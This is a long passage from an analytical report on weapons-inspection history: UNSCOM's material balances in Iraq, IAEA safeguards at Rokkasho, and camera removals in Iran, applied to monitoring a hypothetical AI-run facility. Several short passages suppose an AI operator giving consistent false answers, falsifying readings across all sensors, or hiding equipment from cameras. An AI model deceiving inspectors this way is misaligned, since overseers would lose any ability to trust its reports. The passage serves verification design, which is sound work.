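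UNSCOM had its best results with missiles. Iraq had imported 819 missiles of the types that the UN later banned. It declared that it had used 8 before 1980, 516 in the war with Iran, 69 in tests and 93 in the Gulf War. Another 48 had gone under UN supervision, and Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the last 85. These figures add up to 819, but that means only that Iraq's declaration was consistent. The missiles' supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines. Inspectors dug up the remains of the secretly destroyed missiles and identified engines from 83 of the 85. According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), the commission's members were satisfied in November 1997 that Iraq had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819.

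Bacteria have no serial numbers, and a small vial can grow into a large stock. The inspectors therefore counted growth medium, the powdered food in which bacteria multiply. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a memoir by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives the figures. Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of medium before 1991, and the monitoring team found 22 tonnes unused at several sites. If the opening stock was negligible and Iraq had not exported any, then:

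42 − 22 = 20 tonnes

Iraq said hospitals had used the 20 tonnes of medium to diagnose infections. The inspectors rejected this because neither the types of medium nor the amounts suited Iraqi hospitals. A diagnostic culture plate holds about 20 millilitres of medium, which takes perhaps 0.6 grams of powder. Twenty tonnes would therefore fill about 33 million plates, in a country of about 18 million people.

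A weapons programme could easily have used 20 tonnes. Iraq later declared that it had made about 41 batches of botulinum toxin on the al Kindi line, at roughly 9,000 litres each. If a litre of broth takes 30 grams of powder, these batches alone would have used 11 tonnes.

The totals are less certain than this arithmetic suggests. Some accounts put the missing amount nearer 17 tonnes, which would follow from imports of 39 tonnes and the same 22 tonnes found. In January 1999 UNSCOM declined to present a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm basis for either side of it. The safest estimate is therefore that 17 to 20 tonnes were missing. Even 17 tonnes would fill 28 million plates, too many for the hospital explanation to hold.

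The balance showed that somebody in Iraq had probably grown bacteria on an industrial scale. It covered the whole country, so it could not show that Al Hakam had used the medium, but only a few sites had the fermenters for work on that scale. Together with Al Hakam's odd features, this was strong evidence against the plant.

### What brought out the truth

In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the unexplained materials for biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological programme, but still denied putting any agent into weapons.

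Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the programme, fled Iraq in August 1995. The Iraqi government then admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and deployed them for combat. It also disclosed the production at Al Dora and gave UNSCOM a large cache of documents, but UNSCOM believed that Iraq had still held back whole categories of records. UNSCOM ordered Al Hakam to stop all work that December, and Iraq destroyed the plant under UN supervision in mid-1996.

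It would be easy to give Kamel the credit for exposing Al Hakam, but Iraq had confessed to the programme the month before he left. The sources of evidence contributed different things:

- **Visits** gave the inspectors the plant's layout, its equipment and the 22 tonnes of unused medium. In 1996 UNSCOM also took samples from the plant's waste dump, and later analysis found the same anthrax strain that Iraq had declared. The dump had kept evidence after the staff had cleaned the tanks.
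- **Suppliers** could contradict Iraq without fear of punishment. Iraq claimed that the al Kindi line had never worked properly and cited its complaints to the manufacturer. The company's information showed that the dispute was about the building. A supplier also confirmed that Iraq had tried to buy a special dryer for anthrax.
- **Interviews** were most useful when people disagreed. Nasser Hindawi, the microbiologist who helped to plan Al Hakam, also denied that the al Kindi line had been broken. He told CNN in 2003 that he had been under orders to call the plant peaceful, and that the inspectors had not been fooled.
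- **Kamel's defection** brought out the filled weapons and the second production site. It also prompted the release of papers that staff had written for their own superiors. UNMOVIC relied heavily on Al Hakam's confidential annual report for 1990, which confirmed much of what Iraq had declared for that year.

The hospital explanation failed mainly because of the balance, but UNSCOM could not learn anything about bombs or warheads from the balance. To learn about those, UNSCOM needed someone to leave and the government to fear what he would say.

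### How the remaining gaps became a false alarm

Before August 1995, UNSCOM had reported favourably on some of Iraq's claims, generally because it had accepted Iraq's declarations at face value. It had to withdraw those conclusions, and it became more suspicious of every gap in Iraq's account. Many gaps remained because Iraq had burned the records that might have filled them.

UNMOVIC estimated how much botulinum toxin the al Kindi line could have made between February 1989 and August 1990. It assumed one batch every six to eight days and about 100 days lost to maintenance, which gives 58 to 76 batches. If 20% failed, the remaining 46 to 61 would have yielded 20,700 to 27,450 litres of concentrated toxin, at 450 litres per batch. Iraq had declared about 13,200 litres from that line.

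The calculation is sound, but it only estimates what the plant could have made if the staff had kept it running. UNMOVIC acknowledged that there may have been little urgency between the end of the war with Iran and the invasion of Kuwait, so Iraq's lower figure may well be right.

The evidence for extra anthrax was better. A UN member state had reported in August 1991 where Iraq kept its filled bombs, warheads and tanks during the Gulf War. From their number and size, UNMOVIC calculated that they held about 36,000 litres of agent. Iraq had declared 29,000. Making 7,000 more litres of anthrax would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, an ingredient of the growth medium, and Iraq said that 141 kilograms had been stolen or otherwise lost.

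That match looks damning, and several staff members also told interviewers that production had continued into January 1991, so Iraq may well have made more anthrax than it declared. But the balance could not show whether Iraq still had any in 2003, because it could not distinguish agent hidden in a bunker from agent that Iraq had poured away in 1991 without keeping a record.

Medium could also have been lost innocently. A contaminated batch uses as much as a successful one, and Iraq declared that 11 of the 41 botulinum batches had failed. Staff also grew harmless bacteria as stand-ins for anthrax in weapons tests, and UNMOVIC found Iraq's account of these incomplete. Theft, spoilage and poor bookkeeping are plausible in a country that had just lost a war. Each of these explanations could account for part of what was still missing after Iraq confessed, but none makes the claim about hospitals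 credible.

Before the invasion of March 2003, the American and British governments presented such gaps as evidence that Iraq still had biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no remaining stocks of agent, no filled biological bombs, and nothing that contradicted Iraq's claim to have destroyed them in 1991. UNMOVIC later judged that Iraq had most likely destroyed any extra anthrax in the summer of 1991 as well.

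In the weeks before the war, new evidence was filling one gap in Iraq's account. Iraq said it had filled 157 aerial bombs with biological agents and secretly destroyed them in 1991. In February 2003 it began digging at the site, and by mid-March UNMOVIC had counted the remains of 104 bombs. Iraq argued that another 48, verified in 1997, should be added, for a total of 152. UNMOVIC was still unsure whether the total should be 157 or 200, but two of the bombs contained traces of the anthrax strain Iraq had declared. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March.

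In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM reasonably refused, because Iraq controlled the best evidence and had a duty to disclose it. But an owner who has destroyed the weapons and the records cannot meet that duty, even if he is now telling the truth. A gap in the material balance justifies more digging and interviews, but it is weak evidence for a stock that nobody has seen, and it gets weaker as searches of the likely places find nothing.

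### UNSCOM's independence

UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own and relied on governments for information and specialists. Their support helped it test Iraq's declarations but also gave Iraq a lasting argument that the inspectors were spies.

The argument was partly true. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, the former Votkinsk inspector who had resigned as one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors in August 1998, made similar accusations. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that he had let the commission spy for anyone. UNSCOM needed intercepted messages because Iraq was moving documents and equipment to hide them, but the same intercepts could help the United States choose bombing targets.

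It is hard to say how much access UNSCOM lost because of this. Iraq had obstructed inspections since 1991 and expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997, more than a year before the newspaper reports. The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. But the revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, and it never did. The Security Council replaced it a year later with UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff to depend less on governments. UNMOVIC could not begin work in Iraq until 27 November 2002.

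By then inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years and had lost continuity of knowledge about the equipment they had tagged. At Votkinsk, the Soviet hosts could examine every instrument the Americans brought in, which gave them some assurance about what it collected. Iraq had no comparable way to check what happened to the information UNSCOM gathered, and an owner with nothing to hide might have objected too.

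### The evidence that came from people

Much of the evidence against Al Hakam would also be available at a site without staff. Foreign suppliers would know what they had sold, and inspectors could count unused growth medium or take samples from a waste dump. Customers would notice if the product was useless. A researcher at another institute, who said he had never visited the plant, tested Al Hakam's insecticide and found it weak.

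A defector like Kamel might also provide evidence about an AI-run facility. Kamel ran the programme without working at the plant, and an AI-run facility would still have an owner with senior officials, any of whom might defect. But probably fewer officials would know the truth, and they might know much less about how the plant ran.

Inspectors at an AI-run plant would lack the kind of testimony that Al Hakam's scientists and technicians gave. Hindawi contradicted the official story about the al Kindi line. Taha gave a failure rate of 20% for the botulinum batches when Iraq's declaration implied 27%, and the difference gave UNMOVIC a reason to question the declared output. Other staff remembered production in January 1991 that Iraq had left out. An AI operator could give every questioner the same failure rate and the same date for the last batch, and no former colleague could contradict it.

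## The Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where inspectors' instruments were built in before start-up

If the reprocessing plant in Rokkasho, Japan, opens, it will take in up to 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year and separate roughly eight tonnes of plutonium from it. The IAEA wants its inspectors to be able to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, or about enough for one bomb. That is about a thousandth of the plutonium the plant would separate in a year. Rough figures were enough in Iraq, where nearly half of the imported growth medium was missing, to discredit the claim that it was for hospitals.

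In reprocessing, machines first cut the spent fuel into pieces and dissolve it. Chemical steps then separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste, and another line turns the plutonium into MOX, a powder of mixed uranium and plutonium oxides for new fuel. The spent fuel is so radioactive that much of this happens in closed concrete cells, with staff operating the equipment from outside. As in an AI-run facility, an observer cannot simply walk up to the machines. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling might make nuclear material less accessible for verification.

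Construction began in 1993 and was originally due to finish by 1997, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reprocessing plant delayed by another year*. The plant did not pass the stricter safety review that followed the Fukushima accident until July 2020, and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, still needed approval for its detailed construction plan, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The plant was still unfinished in September 2026 after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a reprint from The Japan Times. Japan already holds enough plutonium for thousands of bombs, AP (2026) noted.

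Engineers have tested the plant with real plutonium, and the inspectors' instruments were part of those tests. Rokkasho is therefore good evidence of how to install a verification system before a plant opens, but much weaker evidence of how well such a system works over years of full production.

### Why the agency started before construction

The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York. The plant was already running, and the inspectors mostly watched the staff take measurements and copied down readings from the operator's instruments. For years afterwards, owners did not have to notify the agency of a new plant until six months before it opened, so any equipment the inspectors wanted had to be fitted into a finished building. At Tokai, an older Japanese plant with an eighth of Rokkasho's capacity, the early retrofits were unusable or inadequate. Ehinger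 and Johnson (2009), whose *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* is the fullest account of the Rokkasho system, write that running new data cables through a completed plant is nearly impossible.

The agency therefore started work on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction began. More than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA spent 1988 to 1992 working out how to inspect a plant of this size, largely at Japan's expense.

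Even so, the agency settled its requirements too late. It received preliminary designs in good time but could not yet say what it needed, and the operator's contracts with its suppliers made later changes very difficult. Observers at an AI-run facility could easily repeat this mistake if they got access to the construction site before deciding what to measure.

### Checking the plant before the cells close

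Design information verification is the IAEA's term for confirming that a plant matches its drawings and continues to match them. The verification at Rokkasho is the closest documented model for observers who are present at a site before it passes to its operator.

The operator first has to show the inspectors drawings of where material can flow, where staff will measure and sample it, and how waste leaves. It also has to state the uncertainty of each measurement, so that the inspectors can later judge whether a discrepancy matters. Drawings that contain commercial secrets or would help someone build a weapons plant can stay on site in a store under both IAEA and state seals, so neither side can open it alone. Inspectors can often check a sensitive component indirectly by examining the equipment around it and watching it in tests.

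The inspectors could not check every feature of the pipes and vessels, so they ranked the features by importance and, depending on the rank, verified anything from all of them to a small random share. They traced the critical pipe runs, and the inspectors rechecked a random selection just before workers permanently closed the cells. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, built them a laser scanner that records a room in three dimensions. A second scan should reveal any pipe that someone has added or moved since the first.

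The scanner illustrates a weakness of the whole method. In 2009 it still needed modifications before inspectors could take it back into rooms that had since become contaminated, so they had an excellent baseline but no easy way to compare the plant with it. They had also tried hard to maintain continuity of knowledge about what they had verified, but Ehinger and Johnson admit that this did not always work.

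Inspectors cannot see the liquid in a closed tank, so they rely on dip tubes, thin pipes that release air bubbles near the bottom. The deeper and denser the liquid, the more pressure it takes to push the air out. To calibrate the tank, someone adds known amounts of liquid, one after another, and records the pressure each time. Inspectors then use the resulting table to convert pressure into volume. An operator that falsified this table could hide liquid in every later measurement without touching the sensor.

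The plant has hundreds of vessels that need calibrating, and the agency decided that slightly fewer than 100 mattered. For the least important of these, it used the operator's data to calculate its own calibration equations. For more important vessels, the inspectors watched at least one complete calibration and recorded the readings themselves, and for the most important they did this three times. Much of the pouring equipment stood inside cells that later closed, so future checks will have to use different pipes. Ehinger and Johnson recommend building permanent calibration equipment into the plant.

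Test runs then revealed errors that drawings and inspections had missed. The input accountability tank is where the operator first measures the dissolved fuel accurately, so an error there affects everything that follows. The Japanese had built an exact copy of this tank at a demonstration facility before installing the real one. Even so, during tests without radioactive material, air collected under the sheaths that held the dip tubes steady, and the pressure readings were wrong. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which took a great deal of time and money. After start-up, the same repair would have meant working in a highly radioactive cell.

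Later tests used plutonium. Staff placed known amounts in the sealed glove boxes of the MOX line, and the inspectors compared these amounts with the readings of 142 neutron detectors and adjusted the calibration. Observers at an AI-run facility would want a similar reference run to record normal operation. At Rokkasho, the inspectors could also test the instruments, because they knew what was in the boxes.

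Verification continues for as long as the plant exists. Inspectors can return at short notice, look again at the places they can still reach, and check any changes the operator declares. This approach suits a reprocessing plant better than a factory of reprogrammable robots, because the plant would generally need different plumbing to make a different product.

### Trusting instruments that the owner can reach

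The agency shares many of its instruments with the Japanese state, and some with the operator, because separate ones, though simplest, would take up space and cost money. It has its own high-accuracy pressure instruments on the 12 most important process vessels. On 80 others it mainly uses the operator's sensors, with a separate branch that carries the signal to the inspectors' own cabinet.

The branch prevents the operator's software from altering the inspectors' copy of the reading. It does not protect against tampering with the sensor itself, which would make both copies wrong in the same way. To detect such tampering, inspectors can connect their own portable pressure gauge or compare neighbouring tanks, since liquid that leaves one should arrive in the next.

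Sealed housings show whether anyone has opened an instrument, and digital signatures let inspectors confirm which device sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since. But a device signs whatever it measures, even if someone has fed it false pressure. To help detect this kind of deception, an inspector can present a detector with a sealed radioactive source or a sealed standard container for which she knows the correct reading. A wrong reading reveals a fault or tampering.

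Samples need protection on the way to the laboratory. The inspectors' empty vials travel through pneumatic tubes, at 20 metres per second, to one of 23 sampling benches, where a needle fills them from the chosen tank before they travel back. The agency's own sensors along the tubes record each vial and its travel time, so a detour or a swap should show up as an unusual delay. However, the operator gives the command that releases the vials, and using the system takes considerable advance planning, which makes surprise checks harder.

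An on-site laboratory analyses the samples, which is faster and cheaper than sending them all to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, criticised the agency for sharing this laboratory with the plant's operator. But according to Ehinger and Johnson's later account, the agency shares it with Japan's state inspectors. This is better than sharing it with the operator, but the state is also responsible for the plant, and Ehinger and Johnson list collusion between state and operator among the dangers the system has to guard against.

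The operator normally has to submit its own figures before it sees the agency's, since it could otherwise adjust its declaration to match. This rule is one of the best protections and adds almost no expense. Observers at any AI-run facility could adopt it.

Authenticating shared equipment turned out to be expensive because most of the systems had been designed with few or no authentication features, which had to be added later. The agency gave up on sharing an operator's instrument that measures plutonium in waste drums because it could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator, the state and the inspectors should each have their own instruments wherever possible, although the experts who met before construction had recommended sharing to save money.

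An AI operator would strengthen the case for separate instruments, because software could produce consistent false readings for every tank at once. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors used to copy the operator's pen-and-paper charts for 25 tanks. Nobody had authenticated those charts, but forging them would have meant coordinating many recorders by hand.

### How much plutonium measurement error could hide

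Inspectors at Rokkasho use the same material balance that exposed Iraq's growth medium. Here every term has a small error, so the result will rarely be exactly zero even if nothing is missing. Let A be the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two inventories, and δ the relative uncertainty in measuring it. The standard deviation of the result, a measure of how far it typically strays from the truth, is then:

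σ = δ × A

The inspectors must decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. With normally distributed errors, a threshold of 1.645σ produces false alarms only 5% of the time. But a real loss of exactly 1.645σ would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be larger than the threshold by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that the inspectors can reliably detect is therefore:

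E = 3.29 × δ × A

At Rokkasho, A is about 8,000 kilograms for a full year. With an uncertainty of 1%, σ is 80 kilograms, the alarm threshold is about 132 kilograms, and E is 263 kilograms, or about 33 significant quantities. If someone took eight kilograms, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. A loss of 80 kilograms would trigger an alarm only about a quarter of the time.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the classic version of this argument in 1990, concluding that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large reprocessing plants. According to Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, Miller calculated 246 kilograms for Rokkasho, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes.

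The 1% uncertainty was the agency's own figure for reprocessing plants, and it had not changed by 2001. Rokkasho is a modern plant and its instruments may well do better, but detecting the loss of eight kilograms from a yearly balance would require an overall uncertainty of about 0.03%. The plant's best tank instruments achieved 0.05% in tests, and that covers only volume. Sampling and chemical analysis add further errors, although random errors partly cancel over many batches. Miller's conclusion about yearly balances therefore seems secure. Ehinger and Johnson similarly say that everyone involved had always recognised that measurement alone could not reliably detect the loss of a significant quantity.

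### Closing the balance more often

The usual reply to Miller is that inspectors don't have to wait a year. Less plutonium passes through in a shorter period, so the same 1% error amounts to less material. The table assumes steady production and includes only errors in measuring what enters and leaves.

| Time between balances | Plutonium passing through | Smallest loss with a 95% chance of detection |
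|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 22 kg |
| Ten days | 222 kg | 7.3 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 5.1 kg |

Miller showed that weekly inventories could detect the sudden loss of eight kilograms. But emptying and measuring a whole plant takes about a week, so a plant that did this every week would have no time to produce anything. Inspectors therefore have to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs, an approach known as near-real-time accountancy.

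The agency plans to check the plutonium at Rokkasho about every ten days, when most of it is in tanks that inspectors can measure. The sampling system can't sample enough tanks at once for a thorough monthly check, so the agency chose more frequent checks with fewer samples. The contents of some equipment, such as the columns that extract the plutonium, never stay still long enough to be measured directly. The operator built scale models of the extraction equipment and the plutonium evaporator to develop formulas for estimating how much plutonium is inside the real equipment.

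These estimates add errors that the table leaves out. If the plant held 200 kilograms in process, an illustrative figure, and inspectors could measure this to within 1%, the opening and closing inventories would each add an error of two kilograms. The detectable loss over ten days would then rise from about 7 to about 12 kilograms. Frequent testing also brings more false alarms. With 36 balances a year and a 5% false alarm rate for each, inspectors should expect nearly two false alarms a year even if no material is diverted.

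Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who wanted eight kilograms over a year could take 0.22 kilograms in each ten-day period, a tenth of the typical measurement error. Inspectors can add up the 36 results. If the errors are random, many cancel, and the smallest loss inspectors can detect over the year is about 44 kilograms. But if a tank's calibration is wrong, the errors all go in the same direction and don't cancel, and the limit is still 263 kilograms. The inspectors' work on calibration before start-up therefore affects how small a loss they can detect years later.

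Lyman's strongest evidence against relying on frequent balances is a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. In 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". A feed pipe to one of the accountancy tanks later leaked 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. Accounting did work in the end, because the plant's safeguards department found the first sign of trouble before any safety alarm. But nobody was trying to hide the leak, and the IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of eight kilograms within a month.

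### What monitoring and cameras add

Solution monitoring tracks liquids continuously instead of comparing totals, as a material balance does. Software at Rokkasho collects pressure, temperature and neutron readings and compares each event with a reference pattern for normal operation. It also calculates how much liquid one tank sent and how much the next received. If 100 litres leave one tank and 95 reach the next, inspectors learn which tanks were involved and when. A material balance would show only that plutonium was missing somewhere.

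This makes it much harder to divert material through an unusual transfer. It is less effective against small, regular losses that look like normal variation, or against changes in plutonium content that barely affect volume and density. The inspectors also have to record the reference patterns when no material is being diverted, because a diversion already under way would look normal.

Seals, cameras and detectors along the routes in and out, known as containment and surveillance, guard against cheating that no material balance can detect. If the operator brought in undeclared fuel and removed its plutonium without recording either, the declared balance would still close, however precise the measurements. The agency has 12 cameras above the fuel storage ponds and six under water where fuel arrives. Radiation detectors record whether an assembly is moving in or out, and more cameras and detectors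 track the fuel to the machines that cut it up.

At the other end of the plant, inspectors weigh and measure each canister of MOX and track it to a store with two independent layers of surveillance. Cameras watch the storage pits, while neutron detectors cover the hatch, the unloading position and the staff door, and a seal secures the back door. If one layer fails, the other should preserve continuity of knowledge, so inspectors do not have to measure every canister again. Losing both would be much more serious, as the removal of cameras from Iran's centrifuge plants later showed.

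Cameras and seals can detect the movement of even a small amount of plutonium, but only along routes the inspectors know about. A hidden pipe would bypass them, so catching diversion also depends on whether the inspectors traced the pipes correctly before the cells closed. Together, these measures probably make diversion far riskier than one would expect from Miller's figure of 263 kilograms. It is hard to say how much riskier, because nobody can calculate a detection limit for cameras and pattern-matching software as they can for a material balance. Lyman noted in 2005 that he had seen no report claiming that the IAEA could meet its detection goals at Rokkasho.

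### When plutonium seems to be missing

Even a clear discrepancy may take years to resolve. At a MOX fuel plant in Tokai, which opened in 1988, powder stuck to the equipment inside the glove boxes, and by 1994 about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for. The operator said the plutonium was still in the boxes. It had an instrument to measure the material there, but the measurements were uncertain by about 15%, or roughly ten kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

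The agency wanted the operator to cut open the boxes and recover the powder. The operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million removing and cleaning the old glove boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that less than ten kilograms remained unaccounted for. The innocent explanation was apparently right, but confirming it took more than two years after the dispute became public.

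At the Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan admitted in January 2003 that measurements over the plant's lifetime had found 206 kilograms less plutonium than the fuel should have contained. A few months later it attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal casings of the fuel, and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these figures so precisely, since plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The original figure of 206 kilograms was also uncertain, because it depended on reactor calculations rather than measurements of the fuel.

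Both cases suggest agreeing before handover on how large a gap obliges the owner to stop production and open the equipment, and how soon the owner must do it. Without such a rule, an owner can keep arguing that the missing material is stuck in the machinery.

### Staff, cost and cooperation

The Rokkasho system includes more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. Reviewing the camera footage takes inspectors a lot of time, even with improved software. The IAEA's project team had around 35 members in its final stage, including experts whom governments provided for free. The agency, the Japanese government and the operator shared the cost. Ehinger and Johnson call the cost a large financial burden but give neither a total nor the number of inspector-days. The much smaller Tokai reprocessing plant needed one inspector on each of three daily shifts whenever it ran, and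 more for the monthly inventory.

The agency relied on unattended instruments at Rokkasho partly because the plant is remote. Even so, Ehinger and Johnson considered well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource. The agency needed fewer people because of automation, but it still needed someone who could recognise when something looked wrong.

The agency also had a cooperative host. Mathews and Iso, in *Collaboration between IAEA, Japan State Authorities and JNFL*, present Rokkasho as a successful example of inspectors, state and operator working together. Lyman expected even the best technical system to fail with a hostile owner, because the team that designed Rokkasho's system had called open and full cooperation the most important factor in its success. That may be too pessimistic, since seals and independent instruments exist because owners may cheat. But the inspectors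 needed the operator to submit accurate drawings, calibrate tanks in front of them and cut apart a finished tank at its own expense. An owner could have obstructed them by refusing any of these requests, even without diverting any plutonium.

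## Iran's centrifuge plants, where readings were falsified and cameras removed

The IAEA's system at Rokkasho depends on instruments that give true readings and an owner who leaves them in place. Both conditions have failed at Iran's centrifuge plants. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet malware made the control system at Natanz show normal readings while centrifuges were breaking. Iran began withholding recordings made by many of the agency's cameras in February 2021, and had those cameras removed in June 2022. The agency has since said that part of the record is permanently lost.

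A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors is 3 to 5%, and uranium for bombs is about 90%. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so plants connect them in groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need to know how many centrifuges Iran has and where they are, as well as how much uranium it has.

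### False readings at Natanz

Stuxnet falsified the readings on the operators' screens, so the plant appeared to be running normally while centrifuges failed. But the staff could see the broken machines and had to remove and replace each one, and IAEA cameras at the doors could record the machines going in and out.

The agency had installed the cameras to guard against nuclear cheating, CBS News reported, but they also let inspectors count the broken machines as Iran removed them. The number of centrifuges installed at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them.

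Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges a year, or about 800, according to the journalist Kim Zetter (2011). She writes that later estimates put the number replaced at 1,000 to 2,000 within a few months. If that means three months, when about 200 would have been normal, workers were replacing machines five to ten times as fast as usual. Warrick, in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, gives a slower pace of just over 900 machines in six months, which is still more than twice the usual rate.

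The inspectors could not learn from the count why the machines had failed, and Iran did not have to explain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) thought Stuxnet could have caused the breakage but did not treat this as proven. The centrifuge model at Natanz often broke anyway, though rarely on this scale.

The plant's output would have revealed less. Iran replaced the lost machines so quickly that Warrick expected the agency's next report to show steady or even slightly higher production over the year. An observer whose only check was to weigh the enriched uranium once a year might have missed the damage, even though it briefly shut the plant down, according to CBS News.

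An observer who relied on the plant's own screens would have made the same mistake as the staff, and an archive of those screens would only have preserved the false readings. The door cameras helped because they belonged to the agency and recorded something the control system did not handle. Authenticated instruments like those at Rokkasho provide a similar independent check on quantities that a camera cannot record.

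At an AI-run facility, robots might replace broken machines and stack them in a back room, where door cameras wouldn't record them. The AI system might not detect the damage either, since it would depend on the same sensors, so false readings would not prove that the owner had lied. At Natanz, the owner was the victim. Observers who find that the readings don't match the discarded machines should consider an outside attacker before they accuse anyone.

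### Counting parts to rule out a hidden plant

In the July 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its enrichment, including a ceiling of 3.67% uranium-235. Inspectors could check compliance at Natanz and at Fordow, the other declared enrichment plant. But a secret plant could fit inside a tunnel, and inspectors might never find it by searching.

The agreement therefore also covered the workshops that made rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible pieces that join sections of tube. Iran had to declare how many of each it made and had in stock. The agency monitored the production equipment continuously with cameras and seals to verify that Iran made these parts only for permitted purposes.

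Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so inspectors can draw up a material balance for rotors:

unexplained rotors = opening stock + rotors made − installed − in storage − verified scrap

In a made-up example, Iran starts with 500 rotors and makes 3,000 more. Inspectors count 2,900 in working machines, 50 in storage and 450 in scrap, which leaves 100 unexplained. Two of the real cascades at Fordow had 166 machines each, so 100 rotors would not fill either one. The inspectors could then be fairly confident, without searching any tunnels, that Iran had no sizeable hidden plant.

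Inspectors have to verify the scrap because an owner could lie about how many machines broke. After a year like 2010, it could claim that 1,000 had broken when only 800 had, and move the other 200 elsewhere. The agreement let the agency check that spare centrifuges stayed in storage unless Iran used them to replace failed ones.

Inspectors also monitored carbon fibre for the rotors and the production of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment. A hidden plant would have needed both centrifuges and uranium, so Iran would have had to evade two separate counts. But the rotor count could not rule out hidden centrifuges if Iran had an undeclared workshop with its own carbon fibre.

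The same approach could work for an AI-run facility if its product needs a part that is hard to make and easy to count. It would work less well for a factory that makes its own parts from ordinary metal and plastic.

### From withheld recordings to missing cameras

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. It no longer declared its production of centrifuge parts, and it ended the extra access that inspectors had under the additional protocol. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly but could no longer demand daily entry.

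The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (9 June 2022) describes a temporary arrangement between Iran and the agency for the cameras. The cameras would keep running and inspectors would service them every three months, but the recordings would stay under seal in Iran, so inspectors would know that they existed but not what they showed. If Iran returned to the nuclear agreement, the agency could view the recordings and recover continuity of knowledge.

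In June 2021 an incident at a parts workshop in Karaj destroyed one of its four cameras. Iran took down all four and showed them to the agency, but the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called its disappearance "very strange", according to Business Recorder. Iran let the agency install new cameras in December, but the agency could not be certain that nobody had made parts there in the meantime.

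Early in 2022 Iran moved this work to Esfahan and then to Natanz. At Karaj, inspectors sealed every production machine before they removed the cameras, according to an IAEA report. At Natanz, they removed the seals only after they had installed cameras, according to another IAEA report (2022). At each step, either a seal or a camera covered the machines. Observers could use the same procedure during handover at an AI-run facility, whenever equipment moves or a new operator takes control of it.

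On 8 June 2022 the agency's board censured Iran for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. The same day, Iran asked the agency to remove 27 cameras, as well as an instrument that measured enrichment at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. Inspectors removed all of that equipment between 9 and 11 June. Gambrell (2022) reported in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* that about 40 other cameras would stay.

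Iran justified the removal by saying the equipment went beyond its basic safeguards agreement, the treaty that obliges it to accept inspections. The agency's own description of the equipment supports this. But the timing makes the removal look like retaliation, and The Iran Primer describes it that way. Iran could do this lawfully because the most useful cameras were required only by a political agreement that the United States had already left.

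### What the agency could no longer establish

According to the June report, the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted "no more than three to four weeks". The Arms Control Association reported Grossi as saying that a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to efforts to restore the 2015 agreement.

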